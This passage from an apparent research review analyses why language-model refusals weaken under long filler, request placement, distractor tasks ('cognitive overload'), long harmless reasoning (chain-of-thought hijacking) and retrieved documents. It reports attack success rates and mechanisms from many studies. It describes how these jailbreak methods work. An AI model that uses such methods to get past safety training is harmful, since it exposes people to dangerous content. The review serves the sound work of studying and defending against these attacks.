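The margin of error on the difference between two of these rates is about eight or nine points, so the early improvement may be noise and the fall at the longest length is borderline significant. Lowet and Kurzeja chose this attack because filler strongly affected the success of the other attacks they considered, which made their defences hard to compare. The table therefore probably understates how much filler can affect this model.

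In another condition, they put a safety instruction before the book. The instruction worked well when the attack followed it directly, but its benefit shrank as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Since distance evidently weakened the safety instruction, it is more plausible that distance also weakened the harmful instruction in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. If so, unrelated filler could make a model more or less safe depending on what it separates from the request. For agents, *When Refusals Fail* found that long padding raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others.

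### Explanations for the weaker refusals

Shah and colleagues propose that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes each new one. On this account, the model still refuses when the surrounding text is unrelated because it largely ignores that text. Attention to a harmful passage can fall as an input grows. *LongGuard* reports a three- to fivefold drop in six safety classifiers between 250 and 32,000 tokens, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that its attention ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Neither measurement shows that the loss of attention causes a model to comply.

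The attention account fits the weak effect of HTML and the steady decline in the Llama models' safety in the length test, but it fits GPT-4o less well. If related text weakens refusals by competing for attention, GPT-4o's safety should have kept falling over several thousand more words, but nearly all the loss came with the first 500. Llama-3.1-70B's strong reaction to mock Latin is also hard to explain if models pay little attention to irrelevant material.

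Refusals may weaken because long inputs look unlike the short examples in safety training, which could explain why even meaningless text such as the mock Latin has an effect. But random words and HTML are surely less like the training examples than a readable article is, and the article weakens refusals more. The hypothesis is also hard to test because nobody has a measure of how unfamiliar an input is, so almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. The training experiment by Huang and colleagues gives it partial support at most, because safety examples without the long texts still produced most of the improvement.

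The third possibility is that a related document makes the request look legitimate. Someone who attaches a criminology paper to a question about money laundering could well be a student, and a model that judges intent from the prompt may give them the benefit of the doubt. If so, a short text should be enough and more pages should add little, as happened with GPT-4o. It would also explain why the matching document did more harm than a mismatched one of the same length.

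Evidence from short texts supports this explanation. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight harmful requests on Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. They generally found more harmful answers after the abstract of a research paper on the same subject than after a mismatched one. An abstract is only a paragraph, so length is unlikely to be the cause. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had the model discuss the abstract before giving it the request, which may have contributed. Related text can also make a separate safety classifier block the input, as some of the same papers did with the classifiers in front of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models.

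Lu and colleagues suggest instead that related text activates harmful knowledge the model already has. This would explain why the answers about hacking and fake news went beyond the documents. This effect is hard to distinguish from that of apparent legitimacy, because under either explanation a short passage on the right subject should weaken a refusal. A test could compare two passages on the same subject, one from a textbook and one from a source with no respectable purpose. Both should activate the knowledge, but only the textbook should make the request look legitimate.

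Apparent legitimacy is the best explanation for GPT-4o's results, but it cannot explain why mock Latin affects a model or why the Llama models kept getting worse as their documents grew. Different models may well fail for different reasons. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* better isolates the effect of length because it keeps the harmful objectives fixed and adds 0, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. Running the same objectives with related prose at each length, and scoring every condition by the same rule, would show how much the subject of the text adds to the effect of its length.

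## Where the request stands in the input

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long document can type the request above or below the text. Shah and colleagues found that this choice affects whether a model refuses.

### Moving the request through a long text

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000-token inputs filled with harmless prose on the same subject as the request. They put the request at the start, at one of several points inside the text, or at the end. Both models gave the most harmful answers when the request came first.

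For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate and the non-refusal rate both fell steadily as the request moved towards the end of the input. Attack success therefore fell partly because the model refused more often, not just because its answers got worse.

Qwen2.5-7B also refused more and gave fewer harmful answers when the request came at the end than at the start. When the request came between a quarter and halfway through the text, the model gave the fewest harmful answers but also refused least often, so this position looks safest by the first measure and most dangerous by the second. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model missed the request, so it neither refused nor complied.

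With 80 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the overall direction of these curves is more reliable than any single step. The check for stock refusal phrases could also exaggerate the effect, because a model may comment on a long essay before declining, and the check would miss that refusal. But attack success, which a separate classifier scores, was also highest with the request at the start, so missed refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

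### Two explanations that conflict

Shah and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results. One is that models neglect instructions that come late in the input. The other is that models give more weight to nearby text as they write, which would give a request at the end the most influence on the reply. Either could explain why late requests produce fewer harmful answers, but they predict opposite changes in refusals.

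Let $n$ be the chance that the model notices the request and treats it as a task, $r$ the chance that it then refuses, and $c$ the chance that it produces a harmful answer if it does not refuse. Then

$$\text{non-refusal rate} = 1 - nr$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = n(1-r)c$$

The table applies these formulas to invented values, in percent, with $c$ fixed at 60%.

| Position of the request | $n$ | $r$ | Non-refusal | Attack success |
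|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Middle, always noticed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Middle, often missed | 40 | 60 | 76 | 10 |
| End, if models neglect late requests | 40 | 40 | 84 | 14 |
| End, if nearness strengthens refusal | 100 | 75 | 25 | 15 |

When the request is at the end, attack success is almost the same under both explanations, but non-refusal rises from 60% to 84% if the model neglects late requests and falls to 25% if nearness strengthens refusal. In the experiment, non-refusal fell for both models. Neglect is therefore a poor explanation, because a model cannot refuse a request it has ignored. The two rows for the middle also show how the models could differ there even if they were equally inclined to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's steady decline fits a model that always notices the request, and Qwen2.5-7B's results fit one that often misses it.

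*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between a harmless instruction's position in a list and whether models followed it, so it does not suggest that models generally neglect late instructions either. The finding is only weak evidence about long inputs, because a list of ten instructions is much shorter than 20,000 tokens.

Nearness fits better with the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes this to models' tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken, which leads training to concentrate its changes on the first few tokens. Whatever most influences the model as it begins to answer should therefore matter a great deal. When the request comes after the essay rather than before it, the request is the last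 thing the model reads before answering.

Nearness alone does not explain why the model refuses, because a nearby request could just as well make it more likely to comply. The models could still use a request at the start of 20,000 tokens of text, since they fulfilled more requests there than anywhere else. Distance must therefore weaken refusal more than it weakens the ability to carry out the task.

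A plausible reason for the position effect is that safety examples usually put the refusal straight after the request, while other training teaches a model to use information from anywhere in the input. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same safety examples, one with the request always last and the other with its position varied. If the explanation is right, the position effect should be smaller in the second copy.

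### An instruction or part of the document

Moving a request can also change how a model interprets it. A request in the middle of a document may look like part of the text, and a model that reads it as quoted material has nothing to refuse or carry out. That could explain Qwen2.5-7B's results in the middle even if the model had no trouble reading the request. Shah and colleagues also had to change the phrase that links the request to the text, because the text comes after a request at the top and before one at the bottom.

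Models treat the same instruction differently depending on where it appears. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested harmless instructions about how to carry out a task. Models followed them 26% of the time when they appeared in a software tool's description and 65% of the time when the researchers repeated them. Content explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, and placement explained 8.9%. A tool description carries less authority than a user's message, so these differences may reflect the instruction's apparent source more than its distance from the reply.

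A control with harmless requests would help separate these effects. If Qwen2.5-7B also does not respond to a harmless request in the middle of a text, its failure to refuse a harmful one there is weak evidence about its safety training. Researchers could also label the harmful sentence at each position, either as the user's request or as a quotation.

Shah and colleagues' test of a browser agent avoids much of the ambiguity. They ran an agent based on GPT-4o on BrowserART, a collection of harmful tasks for web browser agents. The agent's prompt contained a list of possible actions, a description of the current page, a record of earlier actions and a worked example. The researchers moved only the goal, which had the same heading in both positions, so the agent was unlikely to mistake it for quoted text. Attacks succeeded more often with the goal near the beginning than at the end, both when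 the researchers stated the tasks plainly and when they used several kinds of jailbreak.

The agreement across jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are different versions of the same tasks. Moving the goal also changed what came immediately before the agent's reply. When the goal was near the beginning, the prompt ended with the worked example, which may have encouraged the agent to act. Keeping the example away from the end in both versions would show whether the goal's position matters by itself.

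### Evidence from newer models

The position experiments used models from 2024. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* includes a related test of GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers split harmful requests into incomplete fragments, hid the fragments in the text of old books, and ended every input with the same neutral question. They compared fragments placed at the start, in the early middle, in the late middle, and at the end.

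The safety rate varied little between the four regions and was no higher for fragments in the middle. The study counts any answer short of full compliance as safe, so the rate should have been higher there if the model had lost track of those fragments.

This result does not contradict the experiment by Shah and colleagues, because only the harmful material moved and the user's question always came last. The distance between the instruction and the reply may be what matters. GPT-OSS-120B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B normally do not. In published examples from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning often restates the hidden fragments, which brings them close to the reply wherever they stood in the input. Models that reason first may therefore be less sensitive to position, but this comparison cannot establish that because the tasks also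 differ.

The same study also varied the spacing between fragments. The table gives safety rates in percent, averaged over inputs of about 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

| Arrangement of the fragments | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 86.1 | 73.8 |
| Within one quarter of the text | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Throughout the text | 68.0 | 72.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B was much safer when the fragments were next to each other. But confining them to a quarter of the text was no better than scattering them throughout it, so its safety did not decline gradually with distance. Spacing made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-20B's safety.

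In another condition, the researchers placed complete requests at random positions and again ended the input with the neutral question. At 64,000 tokens, the 15 models responded safely to an average of 95% of these requests. High scores leave little room for a position effect. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, failed on one of 100 requests, so if about 25 requests fell in each quarter of the text, it was at least 96% safe in every quarter. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55%, so it could be far more vulnerable at some positions than at others. However, these requests were part of the document, and a model might respond differently if the user gave them as instructions.

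The benchmark by Lu and colleagues could provide a more direct test, since it tries each instruction both before and after the document. But the combined safety rate gives only an upper limit on the difference. The two placements cannot differ by more than the share of cases with at least one unsafe response:

$$|S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}| \leq 1 - SR_{long}$$

$S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the shares of safe responses for each placement. The actual difference between them could be anywhere from zero to 22.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 59.6 for GPT-4o and 86.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate scores for each placement would measure the effect on about 19 times as many requests as Shah and colleagues used.

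Newer models also differ in how well they use text from the middle of an input. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models with harmless facts and reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted stated facts almost perfectly from any position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. Some newer models may therefore still miss a harmful request buried in the middle, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done. *LongGuard* found a similar weakness in many safety classifiers.

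GPT-5 mini sometimes declined to answer when the relevant fact was deep in a long input, so a refusal does not prove that a model found the buried request.

### Putting the request last

Shah and colleagues recommend that software for working with long documents place the user's question after the text. This is easy in an application with separate fields for the document and the question, and it requires no retraining.

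One possible drawback of putting the request last is that the model processes the document without the request to guide it. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could process a request well at either end of the text, so this drawback may be small. For agents, *When Refusals Fail* found that performance held up better when extra text came before the task than when it came after. But the tasks in that comparison were harmful, which points to a different drawback. Putting the request last can make a model better at carrying out harmful requests that it does not refuse.

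The best order may also depend on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models on questions about images, including some that the image could not answer. Moving an instruction about when to decline from before the question to after it lowered refusals by 7.6 and 8.1 points in two InternVL models and raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Moving an instruction also switched 13.7% to 23.6% of items between answering and refusing, so a small change in the overall rate can hide many changes in individual answers. The study was about unanswerable questions, not harmful ones, and it moved a rule about refusing instead of the request itself. Still, developers have good reason to test their own model before relying on a particular order.

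A request at the end can also succeed. Kim and colleagues put the harmful request after the filler, and attack success on Llama-3.1-70B reached 91%, although a jailbreak instruction at the top of the input contributed.

The larger limitation is that the advice only works when the developer controls the layout of the prompt. Someone with direct access to a model can put the request wherever they like. Even in a chat application, a user can type a request and paste a long text below it in the same message. Moving the whole message to the end of the input still leaves the request above the pasted text. To reorder them, the software would have to identify the request within the message, and it could then also check the request separately for harm.

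## Harmless tasks placed alongside a harmful one

A distractor task is a harmless task given together with a harmful one. For example, someone might ask for a recipe, a poem and help with fraud in a single message. A distractor task needs a reply, unlike filler such as a book about horses or a page of mock Latin, which a model can ignore. The harmless tasks may add only a few dozen words to the input but hundreds to the output, so the model may have written several useful paragraphs by the time it reaches the harmful part.

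Distractor tasks also make refusals harder to score. A model that writes the recipe and the poem but declines to help with fraud has behaved well, yet a check for a refusal phrase at the start of the reply would miss the refusal. A judge that rates the whole reply could make the opposite mistake and overlook one harmful paragraph among several harmless ones.

### Early tests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) avoided both problems by labelling every reply by hand and counting a partial refusal as a refusal. It tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered harmfully.

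| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed with unrelated writing tasks | 44 | 47 |
| Alongside several poems | 12 | 12 |
| Alongside a task that the message then cancelled | 19 | 0 |

GPT-4 gave one harmful answer in the first row and 14 in the second. The difference is real, although with so few requests the 44% could be off by 17 points. The poems had much less effect than the other writing tasks. Both conditions included about three harmless tasks, so the number of tasks cannot explain the difference. The conditions also differed in how closely they tied the harmful request to the harmless ones. In the most successful condition, both models correctly answered a harmless control question, so they had not simply lost track of what they were supposed to do.

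In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated that condition with two small open models and got the opposite result. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave harmful answers to 27% of requests with the distractor tasks and 45% without them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0% and 4%. The distractors may have made these models safer, or the models may have tried the harmful part and done it badly. The classifier that scored the replies may also have missed some harmful text.

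Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "cognitive overload" for jailbreaks in a 2023 paper on overloaded logical thinking. According to *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024), that paper covered three methods: using several languages, disguising the request's wording, and reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Unlike distractor tasks, which give the model something else to do, these methods make the harmful request itself harder to interpret.

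In October 2024, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Deceptive Delight*, a report on conversations that mix harmless and unsafe topics. The team tested eight unnamed models with their content filters turned off. Attacks succeeded an average of 5.8% of the time when the researchers raised the unsafe topics directly and 64.6% when they mixed them with harmless ones. The 8,000 test cases came from only 40 unsafe topics, each used in five versions and repeated five times on every model.

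Unit 42 attributes the result to the model's limited attention span, which it compares to human working memory. If that were the full explanation, adding more harmless topics should have raised the success rate, but it did not necessarily do so. The rate was also usually highest after a follow-up message about the unsafe topic alone, when the model had no harmless task left to complete. The 64.6% success rate therefore measures the effect of the whole conversation, and distraction may account for only part of it.

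### The cognitive overload experiments

Upadhayay and colleagues turned the comparison with human memory into a set of hypotheses. They started from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988 to explain why some ways of teaching overwhelm students. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of a task, and extraneous load comes from irrelevant material or poor presentation. Both use up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

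The researchers hypothesised that a language model has a comparable limit. They predicted that as load rises, the model would do worse on an ordinary task and, past some point, fail to answer correctly. If the task is harmful, they expected the model to fail by answering it, because applying safety rules would use more of the limited capacity than drawing on knowledge from pretraining.

The researchers borrowed their method from psychology, where a person performs two tasks at once and a decline in performance on the second shows how demanding the first is. The model had to complete one or more irrelevant text and number exercises and then answer the question of interest. Load had six levels, with more exercises combined at higher levels. Because the researchers could not measure load directly, they counted the irrelevant tokens the model wrote before its answer, and this count rose with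 each level.

Performance on ordinary tasks did fall. The researchers asked six models for code that draws an owl or a unicorn, and the animals became less recognisable as the load rose, until some of the code no longer ran. Judge models also gave lower scores at higher loads to answers to 100 general questions from a chatbot benchmark. The p-value for this decline was 0.0048, so chance alone would produce a drop at least this consistent about once in 200 times. That value fits a comparison of 24 pairs of scores, probably the averages for four models at six successive steps. It supports a general decline but does not identify a point at which a model becomes overloaded.

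Some of the decline may come from disguising the question rather than from adding tasks, since the model had to work out what the question was before answering it. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped producing working drawings once the question was disguised, even without an extra exercise. Another test compared Llama-3-70B's answers to plain questions with its answers to disguised questions that followed an exercise, so either change could explain the lower scores in the second condition.

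### Success rates at rising loads

The researchers then replaced the ordinary question with a harmful one. They used 232 questions from the Forbidden Question Set and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public collections. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first at the lowest load and then after all six levels.

| Model | Forbidden, lowest load | Forbidden, all loads | JailbreakBench, lowest load | JailbreakBench, all loads |
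|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 100 | 58 | 97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27 | 93 | 0 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 91 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 89 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 84 | 11 | 93 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22 | 75 | 0 | 49 |

These rates are cumulative. The researchers tried several paraphrases of each question at the lowest load, moved on to the next level only if all of them failed, and counted a success at any level. A cumulative rate can never fall, and it will usually rise even if the load has no effect, because every level brings more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

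$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With an invented success rate of 10% per attempt and three paraphrases at each of six levels, the cumulative rate would reach 85%:

$$1-0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

A fairer measure is the share of the remaining questions that succeeded at each level. The table gives this share as a percentage, calculated from the published counts, for three models on JailbreakBench.

| Load level | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
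|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 27 | 17 |
| 3 | 42 | 30 | 23 |
| 4 | 48 | 27 | 44 |
| 5 | 40 | 62 | 66 |
| 6 | 44 | 43 | 36 |

Repeated attempts cannot explain all of this. GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to the 100 questions at the first two levels, then gave harmful answers to 42 of them at the third. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of harmful answers rose through five levels, even though the questions left at each level were the ones on which every earlier attempt had failed. This is the best evidence in the study that something about the higher levels weakened refusals.

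The researchers added the exercises in a fixed order, however, so one particular exercise, rather than the total load, may have caused GPT-4's jump at the third level. On the Forbidden Question Set, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on the remaining questions fell from 50% at the first level to zero at the fifth, then rose to 45% at the sixth. Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to 92% of that set at the lowest load, so heavier loads could add little. The harmful question was disguised at every level, and the results tables don't report how often a disguised question succeeded without extra tasks, so the effect of the disguise can't be separated from the effect of the tasks.

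The scoring adds more uncertainty. GPT-4 judged most of the replies, including its own, and Llama-3-70B judged its own replies to the Forbidden Question Set. Upadhayay and colleagues acknowledge that results changed significantly with a different judge and that some of the automatic paraphrases made harmful questions harmless. Success rates near 100% therefore show that these models were vulnerable to a persistent attacker in 2024, but not how much the additional tasks contributed.

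Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six levels because it recognised the hidden questions. The researchers then designed new tasks by trial and error and reached a 53% success rate on JailbreakBench. They chose these tasks for their effectiveness, not to raise the load gradually, so the result is weak evidence about capacity.

### The comparison with working memory

Human working memory holds only a few items, and new ones can push out old ones. Language models have no known store of this kind. Text in the context window remains available however many other tasks the model completes. Earlier tokens still compete for a fixed total of attention, but the model can give most of it to a single sentence.

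The assumption that refusing takes more effort than complying is also doubtful. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token in a refusal as for each token in a set of instructions, and a refusal is usually much shorter. If overload damaged everything the model does, its harmful answers should have become useless along with its drawings. The theory works only if safety fails before competence does, and the experiments did not test this by measuring both on the same prompts.

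Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest cumulative attack success rate on both sets of harmful questions, even though models that struggle with ordinary tasks should be the easiest to overload. Both it and Llama-3-8B answered benign questions poorly from the lowest level, and they often answered the example question in the prompt instead of the one they had been given. Gemini 1.0 Pro may have been too confused to give a harmful answer.

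Upadhayay and colleagues also asked two models to rate the load of each prompt, and the ratings rose with the level. These ratings only weakly support the analogy, because the instructions had already told the models what counts as load. The researchers considered task performance a more reliable measure.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested the analogy more carefully by changing only how each problem was presented. The main experiments used five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of problem: arithmetic stories, chains of facts, and analogies with a hidden rule. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the models also had a side task.

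| Side task | Arithmetic stories | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 97.2 | 45.0 |
| Remembering three words | 88.5 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
| Counting keywords | 82.2 | 94.8 | 40.8 |
| Arithmetic | 85.1 | 94.3 | 38.6 |

The memory task is the closest to a test of working memory, but it had no measurable effect on the arithmetic stories and only a small effect on the chains of facts. The list had only three words, so a longer one might have a larger effect. Side tasks that required active processing interfered more with both kinds of problem.

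Adding more distractor problems generally lowered accuracy, which fell fastest on the analogies. Distractors that resembled the target problem made the arithmetic stories and analogies harder but did not affect accuracy on the chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain. This suggests that the models confused similar material rather than running out of space.

Interleaving had a larger effect than any of the side tasks. Shuffling steps from different problems together cut accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1% on the arithmetic stories and from 49.7% to 18.5% on the analogies. The shuffled prompts kept all the information and were no longer than before, so neither length nor the number of tasks can explain the drop.

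More capable models were affected too. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on questions about legal contracts. As the number of passages rose from 1 to 50, the average score for matching the correct answer fell by 26.9 points to 47.5 out of 100.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to estimate load from a model's internal activity. They left one kind of load out of training at a time, then tested the classifier on it. It recognised larger numbers of distractors well and shuffled text moderately well, but did little better than guessing on side tasks, similar distractors and missing details. If every kind of load filled the same store, the different kinds should have produced more similar activity. The study had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether people and models respond in the same way.

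All of these experiments measured accuracy on harmless problems, not refusal of harmful requests. They show that distractors make models less accurate, but not that distractors weaken safety. A side task that lowers accuracy could make a model miss the harm in a request, but it could equally ruin the harmful answer.

### Explanations that do not need a memory limit

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. They put distractor tasks in the second group, because safety training examples are unlikely to include several unrelated requests in a row.

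Both ideas remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for these failures are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why combined attacks can succeed against a model that resists each one separately. Upadhayay and colleagues draw on both ideas and on working memory, which makes their results harder to count as support for any one explanation.

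One specific form of competing objectives is the pressure to complete every task in a list. Training rewards models for following harmless instructions and penalises them for refusing. If one of four tasks in a message is harmful, refusing the whole message leaves three legitimate tasks undone, and the model may rarely have seen examples of completing three tasks and declining the fourth.

When the harmless task was cancelled, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request. Completion pressure and overload both predict this result, while an unfamiliar format alone explains it less easily. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4 still answered 19% of the harmful requests and the prompts differed in other ways.

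The order of the reply may also matter. In the overload experiments, the harmful question always came last, so the reply opened with a harmless exercise. Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect on the opening words of a reply. This would explain why output tasks can weaken refusals even when they add little to the input, but Upadhayay and colleagues did not test the explanation by varying the order.

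An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model harmless tasks of equal length but different difficulty. If overload is the cause, the model should give more harmful answers when the harmless tasks are difficult. Telling the model that it may skip any task should reduce completion pressure without changing the difficulty. Asking for the harmful task first would test the effect of a compliant opening. The scorer would need to mark each task separately.

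### Long harmless reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the distracting text can be its own reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that long harmless reasoning before a harmful request could defeat the safety training of leading 2025 models. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. None of three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models had succeeded more than 22% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

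Those rates come from prompts that the researchers refined using the target model's responses, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning length. A preliminary test on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, isolates that effect better. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when they prompted it to reason longer.

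GPT-5 mini did not show the same pattern. Attack success on 50 requests was 72% with minimal reasoning effort, 76% with low effort and 68% with high effort. The largest difference is four requests, well within sampling error. The effort setting does not directly control how much a model writes, but these results give no sign that less reasoning would have protected GPT-5 mini.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside Qwen3-14B and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Removing it raised the rate of harmful answers from 11% to 91%. As harmless reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the pattern weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. They call this effect refusal dilution. It looks more like a gradual weakening than a sudden failure when memory runs out, although the test of reasoning length measured only the pattern's strength,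 not whether the model complied.

The content of a model's reasoning also affects whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether some models refused. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can also reinforce a refusal in a small DeepSeek model. Thousands of tokens about an unrelated problem may weaken refusals partly because they contain no assessment of the harmful request.

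### What developers have changed

Early fixes targeted particular kinds of jailbreak. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model resisted every role-play attack they tried. But it still gave harmful answers to 47% of requests in the strongest distractor condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the original overload prompts, which suggests that later safety training covered more kinds of attack, but the redesigned prompts still succeeded 53% of the time.

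OpenAI's newer training for GPT-5 could reduce the model's incentive to complete every task on a list. The training multiplies the safety score by the helpfulness score, so one clearly unsafe section should cancel the reward for completing all the harmless ones. This is an inference from the formula, not a result from a test with distractor tasks, and GPT-5 mini's results against attacks that use long harmless reasoning suggest that the change did not solve the wider problem.

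In another approach, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained the two small models they tested to summarise what the user wants and check it for harm before answering. Mistral-7B-v0.2's rate of harmful answers in the distractor condition fell to 0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 0%. Mistral's improvement shows that a model does not need more capacity to refuse under these conditions. Mistral's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49.5% to 47.0%.

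Before publishing their results on long harmless reasoning, Zhao and colleagues sent their prompts and logs to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four acknowledged receiving them, and the researchers reported that several developers were evaluating mitigations.

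## Retrieved documents and text-processing tasks

Many chatbots and workplace assistants look up documents before they answer, so a harmful question can reach the model with several paragraphs of related text attached, even though nobody added them to weaken a refusal. People also give models harmful documents for ordinary reasons, such as translating evidence for a court or moderating a forum.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

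In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a user asks a question, and a search program called a retriever finds the passages in a collection that match it best. The software joins an instruction, the passages and the question into one input, and the model answers from that. If $i$ is the instruction, $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the passages and $q$ is the question, the model $G$ produces the response

$$r = G(i \oplus d_1 \oplus \dots \oplus d_k \oplus q)$$

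where $\oplus$ means joining pieces of text. Developers use RAG because it supplies up-to-date information and reduces invented answers. It might seem that a trustworthy collection would make answers safer too.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved text. The retriever picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. Eight models behaved very differently with the paragraphs, generally giving many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 questions to more than 500.

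### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues tested whether harmful paragraphs caused the increase by having two models check each paragraph, and counted it as unsafe only if both models judged it unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained an unsafe one. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | All five safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
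| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe paragraphs are much more dangerous, but they are so rare that most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe ones:

$$\frac{0.947 \times 7.9}{0.947 \times 7.9 + 0.053 \times 31.5} \approx 82\%$$

The last column covers different questions from the column before it. Most of the unsafe paragraphs were about malware, and models may be worse at refusing those questions anyway. The increase with safe paragraphs is more reliable because Llama-3-8B gave so few unsafe answers without documents that the choice of questions cannot explain a rate of 7.9%.

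These figures cover less serious harms as well as grave ones. The 16 risk categories include personalised financial advice and unauthorised legal advice, and An and colleagues acknowledge that answering a legal question from a collection of statutes may be proper.

Gemma-7B appeared unaffected by safe documents because it was bad at using them. It refused to answer 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, often because it wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

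### Where the harmful content comes from

An and colleagues compared an instruction to use only the documents with one that also allowed the model to use its own knowledge. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same under both.

The researchers then paired harmless questions with random paragraphs to check whether models follow the first instruction. A model that used only the documents should get every answer wrong. Phi-3 Medium still got 28.8% right, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet in a sample of unsafe answers given with safe documents, the researchers found that models often added harmful information that wasn't in the documents. In other cases, the models used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as adapting an article on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial.

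Llama-3-8B's low score on the random paragraphs does not rule out that it uses its own knowledge elsewhere. A related paragraph may get the model to begin an answer and then fill in the gaps from its own knowledge, while unrelated text gives it nothing to start from.

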